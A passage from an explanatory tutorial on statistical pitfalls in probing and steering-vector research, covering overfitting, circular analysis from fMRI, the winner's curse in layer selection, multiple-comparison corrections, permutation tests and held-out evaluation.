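A trained probe overfits for the same reason, and usually more severely, because training searches for the weights that best fit the labels. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) explains the geometry one dimension at a time. On a line, a threshold can separate one red point from one blue point. In a plane, a straight line can separate three points by colour, whatever their colours, unless all three lie on one line. In general, a flat boundary in n − 1 dimensions can separate n points under any labelling, unless they all lie in a flat subspace of fewer dimensions.

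The flattery researcher has 200 points in 4,096 dimensions, so a linear probe could reach 100% training accuracy even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. Least-squares regression can also find weights that give exactly 1 for every positive text and exactly −1 for every negative one. The spread within each class is then zero, which makes the in-sample Cohen's d infinite.

Regularisation limits this by adding a penalty for large weights to the training objective:

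objective = prediction error + penalty strength × Σ(weight²)

Training now makes a weight larger only if this reduces the prediction error by more than it increases the penalty. Fitting the peculiarities of individual texts tends to require large weights, so the penalty discourages it, and held-out performance often improves. Another common penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. *Classical Statistics and Statistical Learning in Imaging Neuroscience* (Bzdok, 2016) calls the assumption behind such methods, that only some of the variables matter, a "bet on sparsity". For a probe, the assumption holds if relatively few activation dimensions carry the concept.

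However, the training score is unreliable at any penalty strength. As the squared penalty in a least-squares probe grows, the weights shrink towards zero and, if the classes are the same size, their direction approaches the difference in means. Even in that limit, the direction still gives a d of 9 on pure noise.

### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Neuroscientists had a heated argument about the same problem in 2009. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures a signal related to blood oxygen in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels, usually in a few dozen people at most. Like interpretability researchers, neuroscientists have far more measurements per example than examples, and must choose which to analyse.

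Kriegeskorte and colleagues used the terms "circular analysis" and "double dipping" for selecting measurements and then analysing them with the same data, when the result isn't independent of the selection criterion. They counted weighting as a form of selection, since selecting voxels amounts to giving the chosen ones a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. Their example was a simple classifier that weights each voxel by its t value for the contrast between two stimuli. These weights are the difference in means between the two stimuli, with each dimension rescaled.

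In one demonstration, people in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the data to select voxels whose responses differed between any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered scanning runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the type of object and the judgement task with more than 90% accuracy. When they put random numbers through the same procedure, they got equivalent results.

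The researchers had already used the test runs to help choose the voxels, so splitting the data into odd and even runs did not give them an independent test. When they selected voxels without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% and remained significant. The task finding had been an artefact and the object finding a real effect that looked too large, but no one could have told this from the original scores.

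In another demonstration, this time with a real effect, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. They located the region by comparing A with D, correcting properly for the number of voxels, and then compared A with B inside it. At the 5% level, this second test found a false difference in 20 of 100 simulations. Some voxels at the region's edge had been selected because their noise was high by chance during A, and the second test included that noise again.

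Of 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 42% contained at least one such analysis, and another 14% gave too little information to judge. Kriegeskorte and colleagues allowed that some of these papers could still be right, because the distortion might have been small or the main claim might have rested on something else. They also wrote that they knew of no paper in the field that trained and tested a classifier on the same data, because researchers widely understood that to be unacceptable. Computing an in-sample d for a difference-in-means direction also uses the same data to build and test, but it reports an effect size instead of classification accuracy.

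### Correlations that were too high

*Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) examined studies that reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and traits such as anxiety. These correlations looked impossibly high because noise in two measures limits how strongly the measures can correlate. If a personality scale has a reliability of 0.8 and an fMRI measure has a reliability of 0.7, the expected correlation is only √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.74, even if the underlying relationship is perfect.

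Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 papers how they had computed their correlations, and 53 replied. In 28 cases, they had correlated the trait with activity in every voxel, kept the voxels with high correlations, and used the same data to report the correlation for those voxels. Most of the very high values came from this group. Vul and colleagues then simulated 1,000 experiments with 10 people and 10,000 voxels of pure noise. The voxels that passed a significance threshold again had very high correlations, and their scatter plots looked convincing.

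They also offered, for $50, a list of stocks whose prices had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperature on Adak Island, Alaska. They had picked these stocks from 3,315 that they checked over ten trading days.

The paper was earlier titled "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience", and it drew several replies. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, objected that searching the whole brain for correlations is a valid one-step procedure, and that Vul and colleagues had mistaken the later description of the results for a second test. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, called the argument overstated and its main points already familiar. They worried that it cast suspicion on sound methods for correcting for multiple tests.

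Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. Suppose the true correlation is 0.4 and a study tests ten regions, chosen in advance, in 20 people. At a threshold of p < 0.005, only correlations of at least 0.6 are significant, and the significant correlations in Yarkoni's simulation averaged 0.69. They were inflated even though the regions were chosen in advance, because reporting only the significant ones is also a form of selection.

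In *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*, five participants in the debate, including Kriegeskorte, Lindquist, Nichols and Vul, later looked for common ground. They agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size, but disagreed about whether papers should ever show them, even with a warning. Lindquist considered it less serious to report the size of an effect in regions that had survived a proper correction, as long as the aim was to detect an effect. But he thought that using the same data to train and test a classifier would disqualify any results that followed.

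The strongest defence of the fMRI studies was that their significance tests corrected for the search through thousands of voxels, so an effect probably existed even if its reported size was too large. A standard t-test of a steering vector on the data used to fit it doesn't correct for the thousands of dimensions in which the vector could have pointed, so it can't show that an effect exists, let alone how large it is.

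Some statistical tests allow for the choice of direction without new data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues mention multivariate tests, which take all the possible directions into account but assume normally distributed noise. The classic version for two groups, Hotelling's T², also requires more texts than dimensions, so 200 texts would not be enough for 4,096 dimensions.

### Does reusing data really inflate error rates?

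Not everyone accepts that double dipping invalidates a significance test. A Type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, and a researcher who uses a threshold of 0.05 accepts a 5% rate of such errors. Rubin (2024), in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, argues that most questionable research practices do not change this rate. In his view, the error rate applies to the inference the researcher reports, regardless of how they reached it. If someone throws a 20-sided die until it lands on 8, the chance of an 8 on the final throw was still 5%, even if they don't report the earlier throws.

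On double dipping, Rubin argues that researchers may use one result to form a hypothesis and then test it on the same data, as long as the test result is independent of the first result. The reasoning is circular when the same result both suggests a hypothesis and counts as further support for it. He calls this a theoretical error, meaning a mistake in interpretation, and says it does not inflate the Type I error rate.

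A difference-in-means direction fails the independence condition when a researcher tests it on the data she used to build it. The direction is the vector between the two class averages, and the gap she tests is the length of that vector, so the same data determine both.

In the simplified model, the actual error rate rises with the number of dimensions. With one dimension, fitting only determines which way the direction points. This doesn't affect a two-sided test, so the error rate is the intended 5%. It rises to about 15% with two equally varying dimensions, 57% with five and 95% with ten. With 50 or more, practically every test on pure noise is significant.

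Rubin can't use the t-test's p-value from her 200 texts, because those texts determined v. The test is correct for a fixed direction, so if she kept v and repeatedly drew new texts from two identical classes, it would be significant 5% of the time. Kriegeskorte and colleagues ask a more relevant question, which is how likely an effect at least this strong would be if the data contained only noise and someone had searched them in the same way. For an in-sample t of 7 and an effective dimension of 50, that probability is about one in two, while the t-test gives less than one in ten billion.

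Some directions meet the independence condition. The researcher could ignore the labels, find the direction along which all 200 activations vary most, and then test whether the flattering and plain texts differ along it. Because the labels didn't influence the direction, a test that is valid for a fixed direction would remain valid on the same texts. But this direction may reflect the texts' topic or length rather than flattery.

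## Picking the best of many layers

Suppose the flattery researcher deals with the overfitting. She keeps the 32 directions from her 100 pairs, writes 25 new flattering texts and 25 new plain ones, each on its own topic, and computes d at every layer on the new texts only. Each of the 32 scores is a fair estimate for its layer, but the highest is still likely to overestimate the effect at its layer because she picked it for being the highest.

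This is the winner's curse. A layer's score is its true separation plus an error that depends on which texts she happened to write. The winning layer usually has a good true separation and an error that raises its score, and that error won't carry over to other texts.

### How high the best score gets by chance

If no layer separates the classes, d has a standard error of √(2/25), or about 0.283. Any one layer is as likely to have a negative d as a positive one. But the largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. The best layer therefore has an expected d of

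2.07 × 0.283 ≈ 0.59

In about one sweep in ten, the best d would exceed 0.8, which Cohen called large. If the researcher searched all 768 available directions, and they were independent, she could expect a best d of about 0.9. Increasing the sample to 100 new texts per class lowers the expected best d among 32 candidates to 0.29.

In a real model, errors at different layers are correlated because neighbouring layers share most of their running sum. A text with an unusually high projection at one layer tends to have a high projection at the next. An error that all layers share can't favour one layer over another. If the errors at every pair of layers had correlation ρ, the expected best d would be 0.59 × √(1 − ρ), which is 0.29 for ρ = 0.75 and 0.19 for ρ = 0.9. So 0.59 is an upper limit for 32 layers with positively correlated errors.

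The size of the bias also depends on how close the layers' true effect sizes are. If layers 14 to 20 all have a true d of 1.0, with independent errors, the highest of the seven estimates will average about 1.4. If one layer has a true d of 2 and no other exceeds 0.5, that layer will nearly always have the highest estimate, and the estimate will need almost no correction.

An ordinary confidence interval for the best of many candidates can miss the true value far more often than its stated level implies. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) show this in *Inference conditional on selection*, a review of methods for testing hypotheses that the data suggested. They simulated 100 candidates, picked the one with the highest score and computed an ordinary 90% interval for it. When all the candidates were equally good, the interval contained its true value in fewer than 1% of simulations. This rose to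 78% when one candidate was truly 3.5 standard errors better than the rest, and to 89% at 7 standard errors. For the best of 32 independent layers with no effect, an ordinary 95% interval would contain the true value of zero about 45% of the time.

### Correcting the p-values

If none of the 32 layers has an effect and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is

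1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81

Using more texts doesn't lower this figure, because the test already adjusts its threshold to the sample size. On average, 1.6 of the 32 layers will be significant by chance. Correlation between layers doesn't change that average, but it tends to make the false positives come in runs, so five significant layers in a row are much weaker evidence than five independent findings.

The best-known demonstration of this problem used a dead salmon. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put the fish in an fMRI scanner. According to Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* (2009), they showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. A typical scan has 130,000 voxels. When the researchers tested each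 voxel in the salmon's scan separately, some appeared active, but none did after they corrected for the number of tests.

At the time, many researchers would have accepted the uncorrected result. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* reports that early studies commonly used a threshold of p < 0.001 for each voxel without further correction, which would yield about 130 false positives among 130,000 voxels. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites an earlier count of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012, 41% of which reported no formal correction.

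*Go Figure*, an article about images in neuroscience, argues that the salmon study had a single message, which was to correct for multiple comparisons. People often cite the study instead as proof that fMRI is unreliable. The article attributes this partly to the study's only figure, which shows the active voxels before correction, while the corrected result appears only in the text.

The false positives in the salmon's brain came from the number of tests alone, since nobody fitted a direction to it. The flattery researcher has the same problem now that she has new texts.

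There are several standard corrections. For a short example, suppose she tests only six layers. The table sorts the layers by p-value and gives the threshold each correction sets.

| Layer | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 16 | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 9 | 0.026 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 22 | 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
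| 18 | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, five layers are significant.

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result as the significance threshold for every layer. Only layer 17 passes. The correction keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive, at or below 5%, regardless of how the layers are correlated.

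Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, and stops at the first failure. Layers 17 and 16 pass and layer 9 fails, so the remaining layers fail too. Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer layers, so Bonferroni's only advantage is simplicity.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure compares the i-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × i/6, finds the last layer on the list that passes, and accepts that layer and every layer above it. Layer 22 is the last to pass, so the procedure accepts layers 17, 16, 9 and 22, even though layer 9's p-value is above its own threshold. This keeps the false discovery rate, the average share of false positives among the accepted layers, at or below 5% if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence.

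*When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* notes that the family-wise error rate and the false discovery rate are equal when no effect is real, and that the false discovery rate is lower when some effects are real. It suggests that controlling the false discovery rate is more useful in fields that routinely run very many tests, such as genetics. This approach suits a researcher who wants a list of layers to investigate further. If she plans to report only one layer, she should control the family-wise error rate, because a limit on the average share of errors in a list doesn't apply to a single layer picked from the list.

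With all 32 layers, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0016, which is stricter than necessary if the layers are correlated. If all 32 were copies of one another, she would effectively be running one test, and 0.05 would be the right threshold. Neighbouring voxels in a brain image are also correlated, and brain-imaging software accounts for this by estimating how smooth the image is. For layers, shuffling the labels is an easier way to measure the effect of the correlation.

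### The permutation test

A permutation test measures how high the best score would be if the labels meant nothing. It works as follows.

1. Run the whole procedure with the real labels. Build a direction at every layer, score all 32 and keep the highest score.
2. Shuffle the labels. For contrast pairs, toss a coin for each pair and swap its two labels if the coin lands heads.
3. Run the whole procedure again with the shuffled labels, including the choice of layer. Keep the highest score, whichever layer it comes from.
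4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled maximum scores.
5. Compute p = (1 + number of shuffled maxima at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

With B = 999 shuffles, if 37 of the shuffled maxima are at least as large as the real one, p is 38/1,000, or 0.038. If the labels are unrelated to the data, the real labelling's maximum is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the chance that it ranks in the top 38 is 3.8%.

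The added 1s count the real labelling. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) reports that published permutation p-values usually omit it, which makes them too small by about 1/B, and that many software packages can return a p-value of exactly zero. A zero is especially harmful before a Bonferroni correction because it passes the corrected threshold however many tests were run. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact under conditions that essentially require the shuffles to differ from one another and from the real labelling.

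The number of shuffles limits how small p can be. With 99 shuffles, p can't fall below 0.01. Running a separate permutation test at each of 32 layers and applying Bonferroni would require at least 639 shuffles for any layer to pass. A test on the maximum score across layers doesn't need this correction, because every shuffled run already includes the search over layers.

Shuffling the labels doesn't change the activations, so the correlations between layers are the same in every run. If the layers are nearly copies of one another, the shuffled maxima will be lower and the test will be less strict than Bonferroni. The test also accounts for overfitting if each run rebuilds the directions. On pure noise with 4,096 equal dimensions, real and shuffled labels both give an in-sample d of about 9.

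A common mistake is to choose the best layer first and then shuffle the labels only at that layer. This compares the highest of many real scores with ordinary scores from one layer. Suppose none of 32 independent layers has an effect, and layer 17 has the highest d, at 0.59. Shuffled scores at layer 17 have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.28, so 0.59 beats about 98% of them and p is about 0.02. Compared with the maximum over all 32 layers in each shuffle, the same score has a p of about 0.46. Testing only the chosen layer for a high d at a threshold of 0.05 again gives a false-positive rate of 81%.

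In-sample scores need one more adjustment, because fitting inflates d more at some layers than at others. In the earlier example of misranked layers, the in-sample d was 1.99 at layer 17 and 1.80 at layer 9, but noise alone would have produced about 1.90 at layer 17 and about 1.00 at layer 9. Only layer 9 shows a clear effect, and a test on the raw maximum would miss it because it would compare 1.99 with shuffled maxima of around 1.9. Before taking the maximum, she can subtract each layer's average shuffled score from its real and shuffled scores, then divide by the standard deviation of that layer's shuffled scores.

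### An interval for the winner

A permutation test can show that the best layer's score is higher than chance would produce, but it doesn't estimate that layer's true d. The simplest way to estimate d is to score the layer again on data that wasn't used to choose it. Other statistical methods reuse the same data and correct for the selection.

Neufeld and colleagues explain the basic version. Layer 17 was picked because it had the highest score, so the method compares its score only with the part of the normal distribution above the runner-up's score. It then keeps every possible true value of d for which the observed score would not be unusually high or low within that part.

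The table shows the result for two invented cases with independent layers and a standard error of 0.283.

| Winner's d | Runner-up's d | Ordinary 95% interval | Interval conditional on winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 to 2.05 | 0.94 to 2.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 to 1.15 | −2.37 to 1.08 |

The correction barely changes the interval when one layer wins clearly, but when the scores are close, it makes the interval three times as wide and extends it to implausibly low values. Once we know that the score was above 0.50, a score of 0.60 gives little evidence about the layer's true d, because even a layer with a very low true d would usually score just above 0.50 on the rare occasions when it won. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that the expected width of such intervals is infinite.

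A Bonferroni interval for the close race would be much narrower, from −0.29 to 1.49, but its guarantee holds only on average over all the layers that could have won. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a case in which one candidate was truly four standard errors better than the others. The 90% Bonferroni intervals contained the selected candidate's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate won. Because of this drop, they prefer the conditional method, though they accept that statisticians disagree about it.

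Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* that the right guarantee depends on the question. A researcher reporting how well drug A works after it won a trial needs an interval that is valid given that drug A won. An average guarantee may be enough if the researcher is asking whether the winning treatment, whichever it is, has become more effective. A claim that d at layer 17 lies between two values is about a particular winner, so it needs the conditional guarantee.

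Bakshi and colleagues also found a way to make conditional intervals narrower. Instead of always taking the highest score, their method picks a candidate at random, with a probability proportional to

exp(score / temperature)

At a low temperature, the method nearly always selects the candidate with the highest score. Because each candidate's exact chance of selection is known, the method can correct for selection without a sharp cut-off at the runner-up's score. In simulations that selected three candidates from normally distributed scores, the standard conditional intervals were 452.5% longer than the method's when the candidates were close and 98.9% longer when they were well separated. However, the method may not select the top-scoring layer, and two researchers with the same data may get different layers.

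The standard and randomised methods both require an explicit selection rule. If the flattery researcher chose layer 17 because it looked promising in some plots, she has no such rule to condition on.

### Choices that nobody reports

A permutation test has a similar limit, since it corrects only for the choices that each shuffled run repeats. If the researcher tried several token positions and prompt sets, but the shuffled runs repeat only the final version, the p-value is too small. A reader can't correct for this without knowing what the researcher tried.

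Analysts can also reach different conclusions without looking for a good result, because they make different reasonable choices. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often this happens with circuits, which are sets of connections inside a model that supposedly explain a behaviour. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach decisions, and circuits could serve as evidence. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using the same tool on the same model would file compatible accounts.

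Mahale studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom gave the bill to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices, including how to find the circuit, how to disable connections, and which metric and prompts to use. Every option came from a published implementation. This gave 18,480 combinations, which Mahale registered before the main experiment. One of the seven search objectives crashed every time, leaving 15,840 combinations, and 7,561 of those produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about which part of the model was responsible and how large the circuit was.

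Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) was that a large circuit mainly in the early layers was responsible for the behaviour. The next most common (28.5%) was that a small circuit mainly in the late layers was responsible. Fixing the metric, the most influential choice, only reduced the disagreement to 59.4%. Even when Mahale compared circuits of the same size and looked only at whether they were mainly in early, middle or late layers, the combinations disagreed 27.1% of the time.

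Changing the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, made almost no difference. An analyst could have got the same answer with five different seeds and concluded that it was robust, while a colleague using another metric got the opposite answer.

The circuits did contain information: at a fixed size, their statements disagreed 27.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. The study covers only one small model and one task, and a single metric accounts for 52% of the surviving combinations. A direction at one layer is simpler than a circuit, so these percentages may not apply to steering vectors.

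The flattery researcher could still copy the design. Her choices of token position, extraction method and prompt set give 24 ways to run the sweep over layers. She could run all 24 and report the best layer from each. If the best layer is 17 or close to it in 22 of them, readers will have much more reason to believe her than if she reports one sweep. If the best layers range from 5 to 28, she should not claim to have located the concept.

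### Whether the best layer stays the best

In *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, Le and Le (2026) tested how far the top-scoring layer moves when the wording of the training texts changes. They used LayerNavigator, which scores each layer by adding a measure of separation to a measure of how consistently the individual pairs point along the overall direction. They then substituted words or changed characters in every training text, trying to preserve its meaning, rebuilt the vectors and ran LayerNavigator again.

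According to the abstract, the chosen layer moved by up to 17 positions, but the paper's results include two average shifts of 20, both for principal component analysis in a 30-billion-parameter model. The choice of layer was more stable with the difference in means, with average shifts of 0.7 to 6.7 positions across the three models and three behaviours in the main results.

Le and Le also steered at every layer to find which worked best. For the difference in means in Qwen3-14B, LayerNavigator chose a layer one or two away from the best with the original texts, but about 9 to 17 away with the altered ones. In a few other cases, the altered texts brought the choice closer to the best layer.

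These numbers probably overstate the effect of ordinary rewording, because the alterations came from attacks designed to make steering fail. A large shift in the highest-scoring layer may also matter little if many layers score nearly the same. With a probe-based method, for example, the highest-scoring layer for conscientiousness in the 30-billion-parameter model moved by 7 positions on average, even though the overall pattern of scores changed relatively little.

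This instability is a problem for the claim that a particular layer is best, but not necessarily for the claim that some layer carries the concept. A significant permutation test on the maximum score, or one layer that passes Holm's correction, shows that at least one layer distinguishes flattering texts from plain ones. This conclusion doesn't depend on which layer scored highest, because both methods correct for testing many layers.

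To show that layer 17 is the best, the researcher has to compare it with the other layers. A small p-value at layer 17 and a large one at layer 16 don't do this, because the difference between the two layers may be well within chance. Bakshi and colleagues' intervals estimate how good the selected candidate is, even if it isn't truly the best, so they don't make this comparison either. The paper leaves comparisons between the winner and the runner-up to future work.

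Suppose layer 17 has a d of 1.3 on the 25 new texts per class, layer 16 has a d of 1.2, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The gap of 0.1 has a standard error of about 0.14, so its 95% interval runs from −0.17 to 0.37. For the interval around a gap of this size to exclude zero, she would need about 185 texts per class, or about 480 if she allows for comparisons with all 31 other layers.

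She can resample the texts many times, recompute all 32 scores each time and record which layer scores highest. If layer 17 scores highest in 95% of the resamples, she has fairly good evidence that it is the best layer for texts like these. If the top layer varies between 14 and 20, she can report that range and choose within it by another criterion, such as how well each layer works for steering.

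## Choosing on one set of data and reporting on another

To get a fair estimate for her chosen layer, the flattery researcher splits her 100 pairs by topic, so that closely related prompts don't end up in different sets. She puts ten topics (50 pairs) in the training set, five (25 pairs) in the validation set and five (25 pairs) in the test set. She then works through four steps.

1. Build every candidate on the training pairs. A d computed on these pairs is in-sample, so it can reveal a bug in the code but says little about how well a direction works.
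2. Score every candidate on the validation pairs and choose. She can compute d at all 32 layers, compare token positions, set a detection threshold and change her mind as often as she likes. The winner's score will be too high on average.
3. Freeze the choice. She writes down the layer, the vector, the token position, the threshold and the statistic she will report.
4. Project the 50 test texts onto that one direction and report the result, whatever it is. Provided the texts are independent, a d, an interval or a p-value computed here has its ordinary meaning.

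Preparing the data is also part of the first step. In *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, Lones (2021) warns against rescaling variables with averages and ranges computed from the whole dataset, because the test examples then influence the training.

Suppose layer 17 has the highest validation d, at 1.9, and a d of 1.5 on the test pairs. She reports 1.5. If she treats the examples as independent and unpaired, the standard error is about 0.32 and the 95% interval runs from 0.9 to 2.1, which corresponds to an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.93. The monitor discussed earlier needed a d of at least 1.81, which is inside this interval, so she can't tell whether the direction is good enough for it. Picking the best of 32 layers makes some drop from validation to test likely, and the difference has a standard error of about 0.47, so the drop from 1.9 to 1.5 doesn't mean that something went wrong.

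### Why two sets are usually too few

A common shortcut is to build the directions on half of the pairs, then pick the layer with the highest d on the other half and report that d. The winner's curse still applies, because the same held-out pairs are used to choose the layer and to score it. With 50 held-out pairs and no effect at any of 32 independent layers, the best layer would have an expected d of about 0.41.

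*PRISM* (2026), a study of steering in models that call external tools, selects each layer on a validation partition without using the final-test outcomes. It also gives a bootstrap interval for each layer's validation score, but warns that these intervals don't account for picking the best of many layers.

Two sets are enough if every choice is made using only the training set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses five-fold cross-validation, which divides the training data into five parts and tests a probe on each part after training it on the other four. The study picks the layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC out of 32, taking the earliest if there is a tie, and then evaluates the probes on separate datasets.

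Splitting the data makes the direction less accurate, because it is built from fewer texts. In the simplified model used earlier, with a true difference of 2 and an effective dimension of 50, a direction built from 100 texts per class has a held-out d of 1.79, and one built from 50 has 1.63. The researcher can recover some of the loss by rebuilding the layer-17 direction from the training and validation pairs together before she opens the test data, which would raise the expected d to 1.73.

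### How large the bias is in practice

In *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read from a model's activations whether a document is relevant to a search query. They reported results with the layer chosen on validation data and with the layer chosen on the test data. They call the second an oracle and do not use it for their main claims. They measured agreement with human labels using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On an English search dataset, with six models and three ways of defining relevance, the oracle raised κ by between 0 and 0.037. It made no difference in six of the 18 cases, and it would not have reversed any comparison between the probes and the models' own written judgments.

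Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, found a similarly small effect when they probed 16 models for facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter. Reported accuracy was 0.001 to 0.019 higher, depending on the task, when the layer was chosen on the same data used for reporting rather than on other data.

These results suggest that choosing a layer on the test data often does little harm when there are many examples and few layers. Acharya and colleagues had about 800 examples per task and probed 12 layers. Bernardelle and colleagues had more than 11,000 labelled pairs, though from only 54 queries. If no layer has a real effect, the upper limit on the expected best d among 32 layers falls from 0.59 with 25 texts per class to 0.09 with 1,000. The flattery researcher is at the small end of this range, so results from studies with far more data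 don't show that her bias is small. Both teams could show that their own bias was small only because they had also run the analysis with the layer chosen on separate data.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) is less reassuring because its comparison can't show how much picking the best-scoring number of dimensions would have inflated the result. It compares nested cross-validation, described below, with ordinary cross-validation, but the ordinary version used a fixed number of dimensions. Nested and ordinary cross-validation gave AUROCs of 0.905 and 0.910 for one model, and 0.788 and 0.761 for another.

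### When data are scarce

A test set of 25 pairs gives a wide interval, and enlarging the set would leave fewer pairs for training and validation. Nested cross-validation uses every pair for training, validation and testing, but never for two of these at once. The loop for the flattery example is as follows.

```
for each of 5 outer folds (4 topics each):
    set the outer fold aside
    for each of 4 inner folds among the other 16 topics:
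        build 32 directions on 12 topics
        score all 32 on the remaining 4 topics
    choose the layer with the best average inner score
    rebuild its direction on all 16 topics
    score that direction once on the outer fold
report the average of the 5 outer scores
```

This requires computing 645 directions, but each is only the difference between two averages, so the loop takes little time once she has stored the activations.

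The average describes the procedure of building, choosing and scoring, not any one vector, since the outer rounds may choose different layers. To get a usable vector, the researcher runs the inner selection once more on all 100 pairs. The outer average is a slightly pessimistic estimate of this vector's score, because the outer directions came from only 80 pairs. She should not keep the best of the five outer vectors and quote its score because, as Lones points out, the highest-scoring fold may simply have had the easiest test examples.

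*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested whether a probe on a model's activations can predict, before the model writes any code, whether the code will be correct. It used a nested design on 444 programming tasks. In each of 50 random splits, cross-validation within 80% of the tasks chose a layer and a regularisation strength, and a probe refitted on that 80% was tested on the remaining 20%. The average AUROC was 0.881, with a reported 95% interval of ±0.008. That interval understates the uncertainty about performance on new tasks, because all 50 splits reuse the same 444. A standard formula for the uncertainty of an AUROC, applied to the 178 successes and 266 failures, gives about ±0.035.

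Cross-validation can easily end up only partly nested. Acharya and colleagues divided their words into three folds and, for each test fold, chose the layer with the best accuracy on the other two. But the probe they scored on fold B had trained on folds A and C, so when A was the test fold, its labels had already influenced the choice of layer. They acknowledge this as a limitation. Full nesting would have kept fold A out of every probe used to choose the layer for testing on A.

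Cross-fitting is simpler and suits a researcher who has already chosen a layer. She divides the topics into five folds and projects each text onto a direction built from the other four folds. Every text then has a held-out projection, so she can compute d from 100 texts per class instead of 25. For a d of 1.5, this would halve the width of the interval, which would then run from roughly 1.2 to 1.8. The five directions differ slightly in length and angle, so computing d within each fold and averaging the results is safer than pooling the raw projections.

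The interval is only approximate, because each text's label helps to build the directions used for other texts. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) makes this point about pooled cross-validation scores, and its significance test allows for a chance spread 1.4 times the theoretical one. A permutation test needs no such adjustment if every shuffle repeats the full procedure. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) does this with 100 prompts and 8,192 activation dimensions. It chooses the regularisation strength by nested cross-validation and reruns everything on 200 sets of shuffled labels at each layer. It tests each layer separately, so a researcher who picked the best layer would still need to correct for searching across layers.

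She can also avoid choosing a layer. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) trains a classifier at every layer except the earliest and combines their cross-fitted scores with a second classifier. This uses information from across the network but can't show where the concept is.

The researcher can avoid needing validation data for the layer by fixing it in advance, for instance at half the model's depth, as *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* does for most of its experiments. She can then test on 50 pairs instead of 25, but she risks missing the best layer. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) selected steering layers between 35% and 52% of the way through three models, so half depth would have been a reasonable guess for those. It would have been a poor guess for Qwen2.5 7B, where the selected layers were between 63% and 70% of the way through.

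Sometimes there are too few examples for any method to help. Di Cicco also wanted to find a direction for successful repair of faulty code, but of the 266 tasks that the model failed at first, it repaired only 14 on the next attempt. Di Cicco judged 14 examples too few to estimate a direction in a 2,560-dimensional activation space and made no claim about whether one exists.

### Making the choice less erratic

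A separate test set gives an unbiased score for the chosen layer, but the choice may still be poor. With 25 validation pairs, a mediocre layer can easily score highest by chance.

One remedy is to average the scores of neighbouring layers. Suppose layers 16, 17 and 18 have validation d values of 1.0, 1.9 and 1.1, and layers 12, 13 and 14 have values of 1.6, 1.7 and 1.6. Layer 17 has the highest single score, but layers 12 to 14 have the higher average, at 1.63 compared with 1.33. Since each layer only adds to the running sum, a concept is less plausibly clear at one layer and faint on both sides than fairly clear at all three. Averaging is less effective at reducing noise that neighbouring layers share. If the errors at each pair of the three layers have a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces the standard error by only about 3%.

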